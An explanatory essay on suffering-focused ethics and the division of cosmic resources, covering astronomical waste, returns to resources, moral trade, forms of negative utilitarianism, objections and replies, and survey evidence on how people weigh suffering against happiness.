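# Suffering-focused values and the division of cosmic resources

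## What it means for a value to want more resources

Suffering-focused values are moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. The strictest of them, negative utilitarianism, holds that one should minimise total suffering. People with such views disagree with much of the writing on the far future about whether a civilisation from Earth should spread through space. Settling other galaxies could be the best thing anyone ever does if more beings means more lives worth having, but an empty galaxy may be better than a full one if it mostly means more chances for terrible suffering. Somebody may one day have to decide who gets which part of the universe and what they may do there. Ethics and bargaining theory both bear on what each side would gain or lose from a larger share, and on whether the two could reach an agreement.

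### Cosmic resources

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy that a spacefaring civilisation could reach and use. The supply is finite even if the universe is infinite, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that a light signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the sphere within that limit the affectable universe. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe, and it is shrinking. In about 150 billion years, the space between our Local Group of galaxies and its nearest neighbours will be growing too fast for light to cross, so anyone living here then will be able to reach only the Local Group. These limits depend on the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that a model without accelerating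 expansion would need a new analysis.

What remains is still enormous. *No Easy Eutopia*, from the research group Forethought, puts the affectable universe at 20 billion galaxies and about 10²² stars (a 1 followed by 22 zeros). That counts everything light could reach, and spacecraft are slower, so they would reach less. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, at 80% about 762 million, and at 99% about 4.1 billion. Each probe would carry a machine that builds copies of itself from local rock and starlight, so a civilisation would need to send only two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, allowing for collisions with dust. A swarm of solar collectors made from the planet Mercury would supply the energy. If the self-copying machine weighed 30 grams,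 six hours of the swarm's output would power the entire launch. Nobody has built any of this, but Armstrong and Sandberg checked their designs against known physics and concluded that a civilisation able to harvest most of a star's light would need few further resources to reach the rest of the reachable universe.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) draws on that work and gives a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars. It estimates that habitats built from these resources could hold about 10³⁵ biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe, or 10⁵⁸ or more human minds running as software. Both estimates assume that no other civilisation competes for the resources. The star counts in this literature differ by a factor of up to ten thousand, and the two population figures by a factor of 10²³, so no single figure should be treated as reliable.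 The arguments that follow require only that the available resources vastly exceed what any planet could use.

### The astronomical waste argument

An expansionist party wants to use as many cosmic resources as it can, usually to create good lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the clearest statement of the reasoning behind this position in 2003. He argued that stars burn whether or not anybody uses their light, so every year that they remain unsettled wastes energy that could have supported people.

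Bostrom estimated the loss from delay for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which contains roughly 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the computer could run 10²⁵ minds at a time, and computers around every star in the supercluster could run 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that software could be a person, Bostrom gave a second estimate that assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still yields a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

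Turning lost lives into lost value takes three premises. The first is that the lives would be worth living, which Bostrom treats as a weak assumption, since most people suppose that ordinary lives today already are. The second is that welfare adds up, so that one person's happiness does not count for less because many others are happy too. The third is that happiness in the distant future counts as much as happiness now. Bostrom thinks the conclusion still holds if the future is modestly discounted, or if only some significant part of what is good adds up in this way. The conclusion also does not depend on utilitarianism. Somebody who values friendship, noble character or self-expression, and thinks that more of them is better, reaches much the same conclusion.

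Bostrom argued that the risk of the settlement never happening, because of extinction or some other permanent collapse, matters far more than its date. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last years or decades. He estimated that cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, later estimated that each year of delay reduces what humanity could reach by about one part in five billion. At that rate, one percentage point is equivalent to some 50 million years of delay, so Bostrom's figure was, if anything, conservative.

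The arithmetic is rough, but the argument is more open to challenge on its first premise and on the assumption that creating a worthwhile life is a gain and that such gains add up.

### Three kinds of returns

Returns to resources are how much better or worse an outcome becomes, according to a given moral view, as people use or hold more resources. Plotting them as a curve requires a unit of value, which Forethought defines using gambles. Extinction is set at zero, and one future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the first and extinction is exactly as good as having the second for certain. This method works for many moral views, including some on which the results of an act are not all that matters. It fails for some others, for instance because certain pairs of futures cannot be compared on those views.

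Suppose there are ten units of resources, and the holder of each view gives a score of 100 to what they consider the best use of all ten.

| Units held | Linear view | Satiable view | Convex view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 99 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 99.999 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | just under 100 | 100 |

The numbers are invented. On the linear view, each unit adds ten points. On the satiable view, each unit closes nine-tenths of the remaining distance to 100. On the convex view, the score is the square of the number of units, so the first unit adds 1 point and the tenth adds 19. If each holder is offered a choice between five units for certain and a coin toss for all ten or nothing, the holder of the linear view is indifferent, the holder of the satiable view strongly prefers the five units, and the holder of the convex view prefers the coin toss.

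Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is the standard linear view. Large regions of space are much alike, so if each contributes to the total independently of the rest, twice the space allows twice the value. Forethought points out that, on such a view, a perfect society filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Someone with a linear view should also prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed wonderful society confined to our solar system.

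Most people recoil from that gamble, which suggests that their values are closer to satiable. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all happy and free, with minimal suffering among animals and digital beings. Many people would say that this is about as good as things get, and that a second copy around another star would add little.

A view can put an upper limit on value and still be insatiable in practice. Suppose the limit applies to the value of the universe as a whole. The universe is very probably far larger than the part we can see and may well hold vast numbers of other civilisations, so anything our civilisation adds is a tiny fraction of the total. Over such a small change, a smooth curve of value against resources is practically straight, so someone with this view will behave just like someone with a linear one. A view is satiable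 in practice only if it limits the value of the difference our own civilisation makes, and that limit is low enough for us to approach.

Convex views are rarer. A hypothetical example is a person who cares about building a single monument across the whole reachable universe, which would be worth almost nothing until it was nearly finished. Forethought sets such views aside as very implausible, partly because people who held them would accept a high probability of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster.

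### Sharing space, and trading

The shape of the curve determines how hard it is for two parties to compromise. If the holder of the satiable view gets one of the ten units and the holder of the linear view gets nine, each scores 90. At the scale of the universe, the division is far more lopsided. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a majority who want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group of total utilitarians. The majority take the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other accessible galaxy, giving up only one in 20 billion. Both groups get very nearly the best future they could have hoped for.

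Bostrom and colleagues imagine a world economy that has grown to 50 or 75 times its 2017 size. Five per cent of output would then pay every person alive $40,000 a year. In a world that rich, they argue, whether the powerful are very generous or only slightly generous matters much less than whether they are generous at all. A small share of the total would satisfy a great many satiable values, provided that nobody opposes those values for reasons other than the resources they need.

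When two parties both hold linear views, their scores add up to 100 however they divide the ten units, so any star that one gains the other loses. Having similar values may not help. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both prize worship but pray to different gods, and each would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than from a deal with the other. Two linear parties can still both gain if one prefers nearby stars, or wants its share sooner, and the other doesn't care. Sometimes a single use of a resource can also serve both. If one side values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they could create beings who are blissful and wise. Forethought doubts that this goes far between linear views, because the most efficient way to produce bliss is probably very specific and different from the most efficient way to produce wisdom, and a compromise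 would be poor at both. That seems right, so the easy bargains are mostly between parties whose curves have different shapes.

Bargains like these are cases of moral trade, which *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. The relevant kind here is what Ord calls pure moral trade, in which everyone taking part thinks the result is morally better. Ord's example involves two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul eats meat because it is a bit more convenient, and does not think that animals matter morally. Victoria cares about poverty, but not enough to give much. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum, and Paul gets several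 hundred dollars a year to the poor by changing his diet. Neither has changed the other's mind, but both think the deal makes the world better.

The split between the Milky Way and everything else has the same structure. The majority keep the one galaxy they care about, and the utilitarians get the other galaxies, which the majority have almost no use for. The trade works because both sides want resources, but the majority run out of uses for them much sooner.

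It is hard to see how a suffering-focused party fits the three curves in the table, which all rise, though some rise earlier or more steeply than others. It isn't clear what someone whose main concern is reducing suffering should build with ten galaxies. Empty galaxies contain no suffering, and filling them with happy people does little or nothing for that concern. But Forethought observes that from certain suffering-focused perspectives, widespread settlement of other star systems might be a catastrophe however people divided them up, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. Someone with that view has a stake in nearly every star, as a total utilitarian does, but may not want to use any of them.

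## Which views are suffering-focused, and how each judges an added happy world

A view can be more or less suffering-focused, according to Knutsson and Vinding, two writers on ethics who hold such views. The main concern is usually severe suffering, such as torture, rather than everyday discomfort. People who hold these views can still disagree about whether a galaxy of happy people is worth having, because they disagree about whether happiness counts at all and how much of it could make up for somebody's agony.

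### The main varieties

Knutsson and Vinding call negative utilitarianism strong when it counts nothing but suffering. Happiness then matters only for its effects, as when a contented nurse looks after patients better. The philosopher R. N. Smart coined the name "negative utilitarianism" in a 1958 reply to Karl Popper, where he argued that such a view would favour destroying the world. Popper had written that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway.

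In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord rejects the strong view along with three milder ones. On the lexical view, happiness counts, but no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering. Happiness therefore matters only when comparing outcomes that contain equal suffering. The view is called lexical because dictionaries order words in a similar way, using the second letter only to sort words that share a first letter. On the lexical threshold view, happiness can make up for minor suffering, but there is some amount or intensity of suffering that no happiness can outweigh. Somebody with this view might accept many headaches in exchange for enough joy, but refuse a single case of torture for any amount of joy.

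On the weak view, suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. If H is the total happiness in an outcome and S the total suffering, then in the simplest version the outcome's value is H − kS, where k is an exchange rate greater than 1. Classical utilitarianism uses the same formula with k equal to 1.

People who say that nothing could make up for torture may mean that extreme suffering is by nature stronger than extreme happiness, or that the two are incomparable and preventing the suffering takes priority. Brian Tomasik separates these claims in Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* and defends the one about priority. The difference matters because a discovery about brains could refute the claim about strength but hardly the one about priority.

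Minimalist views are about what is good, while negative utilitarianism is about what one ought to do. On a minimalist view, nothing is good in itself, and an outcome is better the fewer bads it contains. Ajantaival (2024), of the nonprofit Center for Reducing Suffering, contrasts these views with offsetting views, on which enough good can outweigh any amount of bad. A strong negative utilitarian need not be a minimalist. The philosopher David Pearce, for example, thinks that happiness has positive value but that nobody has a duty to create more of it.

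Minimalists also disagree about what is bad. On tranquilism, which Lukas Gloor proposed, it is bad to crave that one's present experience be different. A moment without that craving is as good as a moment can be, whether it is blissful or merely calm. On antifrustrationism, which Christoph Fehige defended in 1998, it is bad for a preference to go unsatisfied. Giving someone a new preference and then satisfying it is no better than never creating the preference.

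The asymmetry about creating people is the narrower claim that creating a miserable person is bad and creating a happy person is neutral. It does not make a view suffering-focused on its own, because someone could accept it and still think that making an existing person happier is as important as relieving similar pain. But people who accept it tend to move toward a suffering-focused view when they think about the far future, because almost no one affected exists yet.

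Other suffering-focused views do not depend on totals. Ragnar Ohlsson proposed in 1979 that it is unacceptable to benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if it means somebody else's death, degradation or unbearable suffering. He treats this as a binding norm that always takes precedence. Other philosophers give priority to a duty to reduce suffering but add rights that protect life and autonomy, or apply that priority only to politics.

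Ord wrote that, to his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) replied with a list of academics who endorsed it or a similar view, including Clark Wolf, Thomas Metzinger and Ingemar Hedenius. Several of them hold only a similar view, so strict negative utilitarianism does seem to be rare.

### Three galaxies

Suppose somebody could add an inhabited galaxy to the universe, so far away that nothing in it ever affects anyone elsewhere. The isolation matters because even a strong negative utilitarian can value happy people when they are useful to others. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars, with ten billion people around each as in Bostrom's more cautious estimate, would hold 10²¹ people. Suppose also that this is the total number of lives.

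In the untroubled galaxy, every life is happy and nobody suffers. The one-victim galaxy is the same except that one person spends a whole life in agony. The risky galaxy will turn out like the untroubled one, except for a one-in-a-million chance that everyone in it will live in agony. Let *a* be the amount of suffering in a life of agony divided by the amount of happiness in a happy life. The table compares adding each galaxy with adding nothing, with outcomes in the last column weighted by their probability.

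| View | Untroubled galaxy | One-victim galaxy | Risky galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Better | Better, unless *a* exceeds 10²¹ | Better, unless *a* exceeds about a million |
| Weak, with exchange rate *k* | Better | Better, unless *k* × *a* exceeds 10²¹ | Better, unless *k* × *a* exceeds about a million |
| Lexical threshold | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Lexical | Better | Worse | Worse |
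| Strong negative utilitarianism | Indifferent | Worse | Worse |
| Tranquilism | Indifferent, if nobody ever craves a change | Worse | Worse |
| Antifrustrationism | Indifferent, if no preference goes unsatisfied | Worse | Worse |
| Asymmetry about creating people | Neutral | Worse, on the simplest reading | Worse, on the simplest reading |
| Ohlsson's norm | Permitted | Forbidden, if the norm covers people not yet born | Depends on whether the norm covers risks |

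A strong negative utilitarian is indifferent to whether the untroubled galaxy exists, and would be indifferent to a billion like it. The other two galaxies are both bad on this view. The risky one contains 10¹⁵ lives of agony in expectation, so avoiding it is a quadrillion times as important as avoiding the galaxy with one victim.

On the weak view, any galaxy is worth adding if *H* is greater than *kS*. The one-victim galaxy passes that test on almost any exchange rate, because to fail it, one life would have to outweigh 10²¹ others. The risky galaxy is harder to accept, and its size makes no difference, since doubling the population doubles both the likely happiness and the possible agony. If *k* is 10 and *a* is 1,000, their product is 10,000 and both galaxies are worth adding. If *k* is 1,000 and *a* is 10,000, their product is ten million and only the one-victim galaxy is worth adding.

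*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* applies the same comparison to the long-term future by setting the ratio of goods to bads that a person considers enough against the ratio they expect. Someone who requires three units of happiness per unit of suffering should welcome a future that will probably contain five, and oppose one that will probably contain two. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree about whether to welcome the future because their forecasts differ.

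If a lexical view gives any chance of agony precedence over any amount of happiness, then even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single victim is enough to reject an otherwise happy galaxy. Nobody could guarantee that a real galaxy would stay free of agony, so in practice someone with a lexical view would nearly always side with the strong negative utilitarian. They could avoid this by ignoring very small chances, but they would then have to say how small a chance must be before it can be ignored.

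The minimalist verdicts depend on how untroubled the happy lives are. Ordinary happy people get bored, long for things and lose arguments. Most also die while still wanting to live, and antifrustrationism counts that unsatisfied preference as bad. A galaxy of people who never felt pain could therefore, on this view, still be worse than an empty one.

Philosophers dispute whether the asymmetry about creating people implies that a mostly happy galaxy would be bad. This seems to follow if happy lives add nothing to an outcome and miserable lives count against it, and some have concluded that the asymmetry favours human extinction. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel that disputes the inference.

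Richard Ryder, who calls his view painism, measures moral significance by the pain of whoever suffers most and does not add up pain across individuals. Taken literally, this means that if someone on Earth already suffers as badly as the victim in the new galaxy, adding that victim makes things no worse, and neither would adding 10²¹ of them. Most suffering-focused people who worry about space settlement are concerned about its scale, so they need a view that adds up suffering across individuals.

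### Why suffering might come first

The main argument starts from the premise that absent happiness harms nobody. Knutsson and Vinding ask the reader to picture empty space, and they see nothing missing from it, because nobody is there to regret the lack of happiness.

Another premise is that other people's happiness does not compensate a person who suffers. The victim in the one-victim galaxy gets nothing from everyone else's joy. They have not agreed to their suffering, and they may judge that nothing could make up for it or be in too much distress to judge anything.

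These premises describe who gets hurt. Drawing a conclusion from them also requires a principle about justification, something like "a benefit that nobody would miss cannot justify a severe harm that somebody has to endure." If that is right, the happiness in the galaxy cannot justify the agony in it, and preventing the agony comes first.

Ordinary moral language gives the argument some support, since words such as "emergency" apply to suffering and other harms but, as Knutsson and Vinding observe, hardly ever to missed chances for joy. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld. Suppose a harmless drug could give people a joy as intense as the agony that surgical anaesthesia prevents. If happiness and suffering were morally symmetrical, giving the drug to people who feel fine would be as important as giving anaesthesia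 to surgical patients. Mayerfeld thinks it plainly is not.

One objection to the premise about absent happiness is that it also seems to imply that creating miserable people harms nobody. If never existing is not worse for someone who would have been happy, it seems that it cannot be better for someone who would have been miserable. One reply is that existence can make somebody worse off than never existing but cannot make anybody better off. Caviola and colleagues cite Nebel's argument that this position is more defensible than it first appears. The position is consistent, but people who do not already find the asymmetry attractive have little reason to accept it.

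The premise about compensation is also a problem for total negative utilitarianism. Relieving two people's pain does not compensate a third person who is hurt in order to do it, yet a view that minimises total suffering would require hurting the third. Ryder avoids the problem by refusing to add pain across people. Anyone who does add it has to say that relief for some can justify harm to others but that new happiness cannot. The argument therefore depends mostly on the connecting principle and on the idea that removing a problem differs in kind from adding a joy. People who find that idea obvious tend to become suffering-focused, unlike those who think of a missing joy as a loss.

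The philosopher Thomas Hurka tested negative utilitarianism with a case much like the one-victim galaxy. If one could create billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom would have a brief toothache, the view implies that one should create nothing, which Hurka called absurd. Knutsson and Vinding reply that our judgements about such cases may be biased, that rival theories have worse implications, and that nobody can create such worlds anyway, because any real attempt would carry serious risks. The point about risks is sound, but it concerns a case closer to the risky galaxy and doesn't explain why the toothache should settle Hurka's original case. A lexical threshold view can avoid the absurdity, since a toothache can fall below the threshold.

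The case is much more contested if a lifetime of agony replaces the toothache. Critics have raised this as the "near-perfect paradise vs. small hell" objection, and an essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) responds by comparing it with what rival views imply.

### Ord's objections

Ord has a separate argument against each form of negative utilitarianism. Against the strong form, Ord imagines a utopia full of love and joy and free of suffering that is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its inhabitants only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. A strong negative utilitarian who could prevent this would have no reason to do so. Against the lexical form, Ord adds that one inhabitant pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. If reducing everyone to muzak and potatoes would prevent that tiny pain, the lexical view makes it obligatory, even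 though the person who was pricked thinks smelling the rose was worth it.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding answers that both stories rely on status quo bias. They begin with happy people and then take something away, so readers imagine disappointment and loss, which the thought experiment is supposed to exclude. Vinding suggests starting with no world and choosing whether to create blissful people or perfectly untroubled ones. Choosing the untroubled people is then much less clearly a mistake.

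That reply helps more with added galaxies, where nobody exists beforehand to lose anything, than with Ord's utopia as Ord describes it. Many people will still think the utopia's inhabitants have something worth protecting, even if they would never notice its absence.

Ord objects to the lexical threshold view by considering a series of pains that runs from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely less intense than the one before. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the next, then agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. Some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so a large enough amount must be able to outweigh agony. To avoid that conclusion, one has to accept a sudden jump, either between two nearly identical pains or at a later step in the argument. *Against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a numerical example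 of the jump. If the threshold is 10,000 units of pain, the view implies that it is better for an unimaginably large number of people to suffer 9,999 units each than for one person to suffer 10,001.

Vinding replies that Ord assumes value can be added and multiplied like ordinary numbers, an assumption that rules out lexical views from the start. Someone with a lexical view needs to claim only that some suffering is worse than any number of milder pains, not that it is infinitely worse or that there is a sharp threshold.

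But the argument works without numbers. For each pain in the row, one can ask whether enough people with the next pain down would be worse than one person with this one. If the answer is always yes, and "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, then enough pinpricks are worse than agony. A defender of thresholds has to answer no at some point, say that there is no fact about exactly where the answer changes, or deny that "worse than" carries over. The idea that there is no exact point has some plausibility, since no exact number of hairs makes someone bald. It is still a real drawback, but other philosophers have accepted it for reasons unrelated to suffering. Nebel, in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, develops a lexical-threshold theory so that people who add up welfare need not prefer a vast number of mediocre lives to many excellent ones.

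Ord objects to the weak view by asking what "suffering counts double" could mean when there is no natural unit for comparing suffering with happiness. If the unit is moral importance, then one unit of each matters equally by definition, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. Vinding proposes felt intensity as the unit. Benthamite, who made a short video on the subject, proposes a more physical measure. One unit of happiness is the happiness of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the suffering of the most miserable brain that could be built from the same number. This measure is convenient for dividing up galaxies because it compares what a given quantity of matter could produce. The exchange rate still depends on the choice of unit, so a *k* of 2 on one scale might be a *k* of 20 on another.

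Ord's main objection applies to every form. People often accept suffering for the sake of happiness, as when they stay hungry to see the end of a film. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each contributes to their wellbeing. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the trade is morally bad even though it makes everyone better off.

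Vinding answers that the extra weight given to suffering can be part of wellbeing itself. Intense suffering may be worse for a person than equally intense happiness is good for them, in which case the trade does not make anyone better off. This is enough to defend the weak view, but the strong view needs the bolder claim that a blissfully happy person is no better off than an untroubled one. Epicureans and many Buddhists have believed that, and Vinding adds that much of what looks like the pursuit of pleasure is an escape from boredom, craving or embarrassment. That is true of some pleasures, but it seems too strong to say it of all of them.

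### Bliss against torture

Many objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that are just as damaging to classical utilitarianism, so they do little to decide between the two. Gustafsson's draft paper *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022) offers a case meant to have no such counterpart. In one outcome, everybody enjoys a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person endures a century of torture and everybody else has a century with no pleasure and no pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so a negative utilitarian who adds up pain must choose the torture. Yet the blissful outcome is more equal, contains less torture, and seems better for everyone.

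Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, points out that a lexical threshold view gives the right answer here, because no number of pinpricks is worse than torture. Without the bliss, classical utilitarians would also have to choose the torture over enough pinpricks. Vinding then offers a counterpart with two outcomes. In one, everybody lives a century that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, and everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, the tiny pleasures outweigh the first person's century of torture, so classical utilitarianism favours the world in which everybody is tortured.

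This result seems as bad as the one in Gustafsson's case, and perhaps worse. But it does not answer his objection to the version of negative utilitarianism he attacked. Vinding instead adopts a threshold for severe pain, and Gustafsson has a case against that too. Suppose that everyone gets a century of bliss, after which one person feels the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. The alternative is that everyone gets a century of pain just short of severe. On a sharp threshold view, the century of pain is better. Vinding replies that someone could put the threshold between discomfort and genuine pain, where the choice looks less strange, or deny that the threshold is sharp. Suffering-focused people thus have to explain either why pinpricks can add up to something as bad as torture or why nearly severe pains can never add up to something as bad as a severe one.

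### What offsetting views have to accept

Offsetting views also have problems. The repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, is that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The very repugnant conclusion is that the second population would still be better if it also included any number of people with horrible lives, as long as it had enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

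Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* uses this conclusion as an objection to offsetting views, and asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme and unending suffering of trillions. The question is practical in a very large civilisation, because even a rare misfortune would happen to many people. Anyone who accepts the risky galaxy for its expected value should also accept a galaxy in which one person in a million is certain to live in agony. That is 10¹⁵ people, more than a hundred thousand times Earth's present population.

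Ajantaival finds the same problem within a single life. On an offsetting view, a life with years of unbearable agony and enough pleasure could be better than a completely untroubled life.

Weak negative utilitarians face all of this too. A larger *k* means that more happy lives are needed to outweigh the horrible ones, but some number is always enough. Ajantaival grants that minimalist views have comparable implications but argues that theirs are the least repugnant, partly because they never allow unbearable suffering for the sake of pleasures that relieve no suffering. The distinction is fair, but a minimalist who simply adds up pain would still let one person be tortured to spare enough others a pinprick. The very repugnant conclusion therefore supports thresholds more than it supports strong negative utilitarianism.

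### How people weigh suffering in surveys

Many of these arguments appeal to what seems plausible, so it helps to know what non-philosophers find plausible. Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 474 Americans imagined a world where some people constantly feel as if they are falling in love and the others feel as if they are being tortured, or one where everybody alternates between the two. They then said what share of the people, or of the time, would have to be happy for it to be better that the world exists than not. The average answer was about 75% in both versions.

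Torture may simply be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers tried a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with −1 and +1 as barely noticeable feelings. The 356 participants gave these average shares of happy people:

| | Extreme happiness | Mild happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme suffering | 72% | 82% |
| Mild suffering | 62% | 65% |

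These figures are not reliable as exchange rates. Participants wanted about 2.6 people in extreme bliss to outweigh each person in the worst suffering imaginable, and about 1.6 to outweigh each person in barely noticeable suffering. Taken at face value, that makes the worst suffering imaginable less than twice as bad as the slightest. Participants were probably giving a share of happy people that felt comfortably above half.

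In a third experiment, 278 participants were told that an hour of the happiness and an hour of the suffering would together feel exactly neutral to the people concerned. The average required share was still about 61%. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, as a classical utilitarian would.

The pattern did not appear when the question was about adding someone new. A group of 157 people rated the addition of one person to a world of a million people who felt neither good nor bad, on a scale where 4 meant no change in value. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. These scores are almost equally far from 4, so these participants rejected the asymmetry about creating people. In questionnaires by the economist Dean Spears, nearly 75% of respondents thought that a couple deciding whether to have a child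 should consider both the chance that the child's life would be full of happiness and the chance that it would be full of suffering. Only 15% thought that just the chance of suffering was relevant.

Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, suggests that the wording of the questions may explain the apparent contradiction. Participants in the first three experiments were all asked what share of people must be happy for a world to be positive. Those who regard a world as roughly neutral when 40% to 60% of its people are happy would answer "60%". If asked when a world becomes negative, they might answer "60% unhappy", which would mean they weigh happiness and unhappiness equally. Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval. of Caviola et al, 2022 "Population ethical intuitions"*, also reports that an anonymous evaluator doubted whether participants followed the arithmetic. In a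 later experiment, fewer than half of participants noticed that two populations contained the same total happiness.

*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the surveyed asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total for humanity. That result depends on treating the average answers as exchange rates between happiness and suffering, which the scale experiment does not support. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues more modestly that people care more about population size when lives are bad. This is consistent with an earlier study by Spears, in which 69% of participants preferred a smaller population to a larger one if the lives were bad, but only 46% preferred the larger population if the lives were excellent.

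Averages may also hide people who would refuse any exchange. In a pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would give one person a minute of intense pain in order to give ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. Nobody would, and 13 said no number of beneficiaries would be enough. Vinding cites an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45% would not endure a minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. Both samples are small, and refusing to hurt someone is different from judging that a world is bad. But people who answer this way have no exchange rate to average, and a group split between them and classical utilitarians could produce a mean of three to one that no member believed.

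## Whether the returns are zero, negative or positive

To someone who cares only about reducing suffering, an extra galaxy can be worthless, harmful or valuable. It is worthless if that person owns it but has no use for it. It is harmful if somebody else fills it with people, some of whom will suffer. Taking a galaxy away from someone who would have filled it with people is valuable, even if nobody then uses it. So the returns such a person gets from resources depend on who gains the resources and who, if anyone, loses them.

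### Two parties and an idle remainder

A small model keeps these cases apart. An expansionist party uses *x* units of resources, and each unit it uses produces an amount *s* of suffering. A suffering-focused party holds *y* units, and the remaining units are idle. Suppose for now that the suffering-focused party accepts the strong form of negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts, and that it has no use for its own units. The value of an outcome to this party is

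V = −*s* × *x*

and *y* does not appear in the formula at all.

The quantity *s* is an average over many units and, when outcomes are uncertain, an expected value. It is 0.02 whether each unit is certain to produce 0.02 of suffering or has a 2% chance of producing 1 and otherwise produces none.

If the supply grows by one unit and the expansionist uses it, V falls by *s*. Faster spacecraft would have this effect on a large scale, because they would bring more galaxies within reach.

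If the new unit goes to the suffering-focused party instead, V cannot fall. The party can always leave the unit idle, an assumption economists call free disposal. Doing so leaves V unchanged, and the party will use the unit only if that is better. The unit is worth more than zero if the party has a use for it, and zero otherwise.

Finally, suppose the supply is fixed and the expansionist loses one unit, which then sits idle. V rises by *s* whether the suffering-focused party owns that unit or nobody does.

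The party's gain from receiving a unit therefore depends on where the unit comes from. A unit that would otherwise have stayed idle is worth only what the party can do with it, while one that the expansionist would have used is worth *s* more.

### A hundred units

Suppose there are 100 units of resources and *s*, the suffering per unit the expansionist uses, is 0.02. If the expansionist uses everything, total suffering is 2. Suppose also that the suffering-focused party's first unit supports research that shows the expansionist how to cut suffering per unit by 5%, from 0.02 to 0.019, without giving anything up. Further units add nothing to the research.

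| Expansionist uses | Suffering-focused party holds | Idle and unowned | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 | 1.98 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 50 | 1 | 49 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The first unit the party owns is worth about six times as much to it as a unit that goes unused. After that, it gains no more from owning another unit than from that unit going unused, which is why the two rows with 0.95 are equal. This party is about as satiable as possible in its own use of resources.

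But that first unit removes only 6% of the suffering. On a scale where full use by the expansionist scores 0 and no use at all scores 100, the party with one unit gets 6 points. In the earlier ten-unit example, the holder of the satiable view got 90 points from a single unit and had little stake in the other nine. Here, every further unit that the expansionist gives up, including the last, adds 0.95 points. The party is easily satisfied in its own use of resources, but its desire for others to hold back is linear and therefore insatiable.

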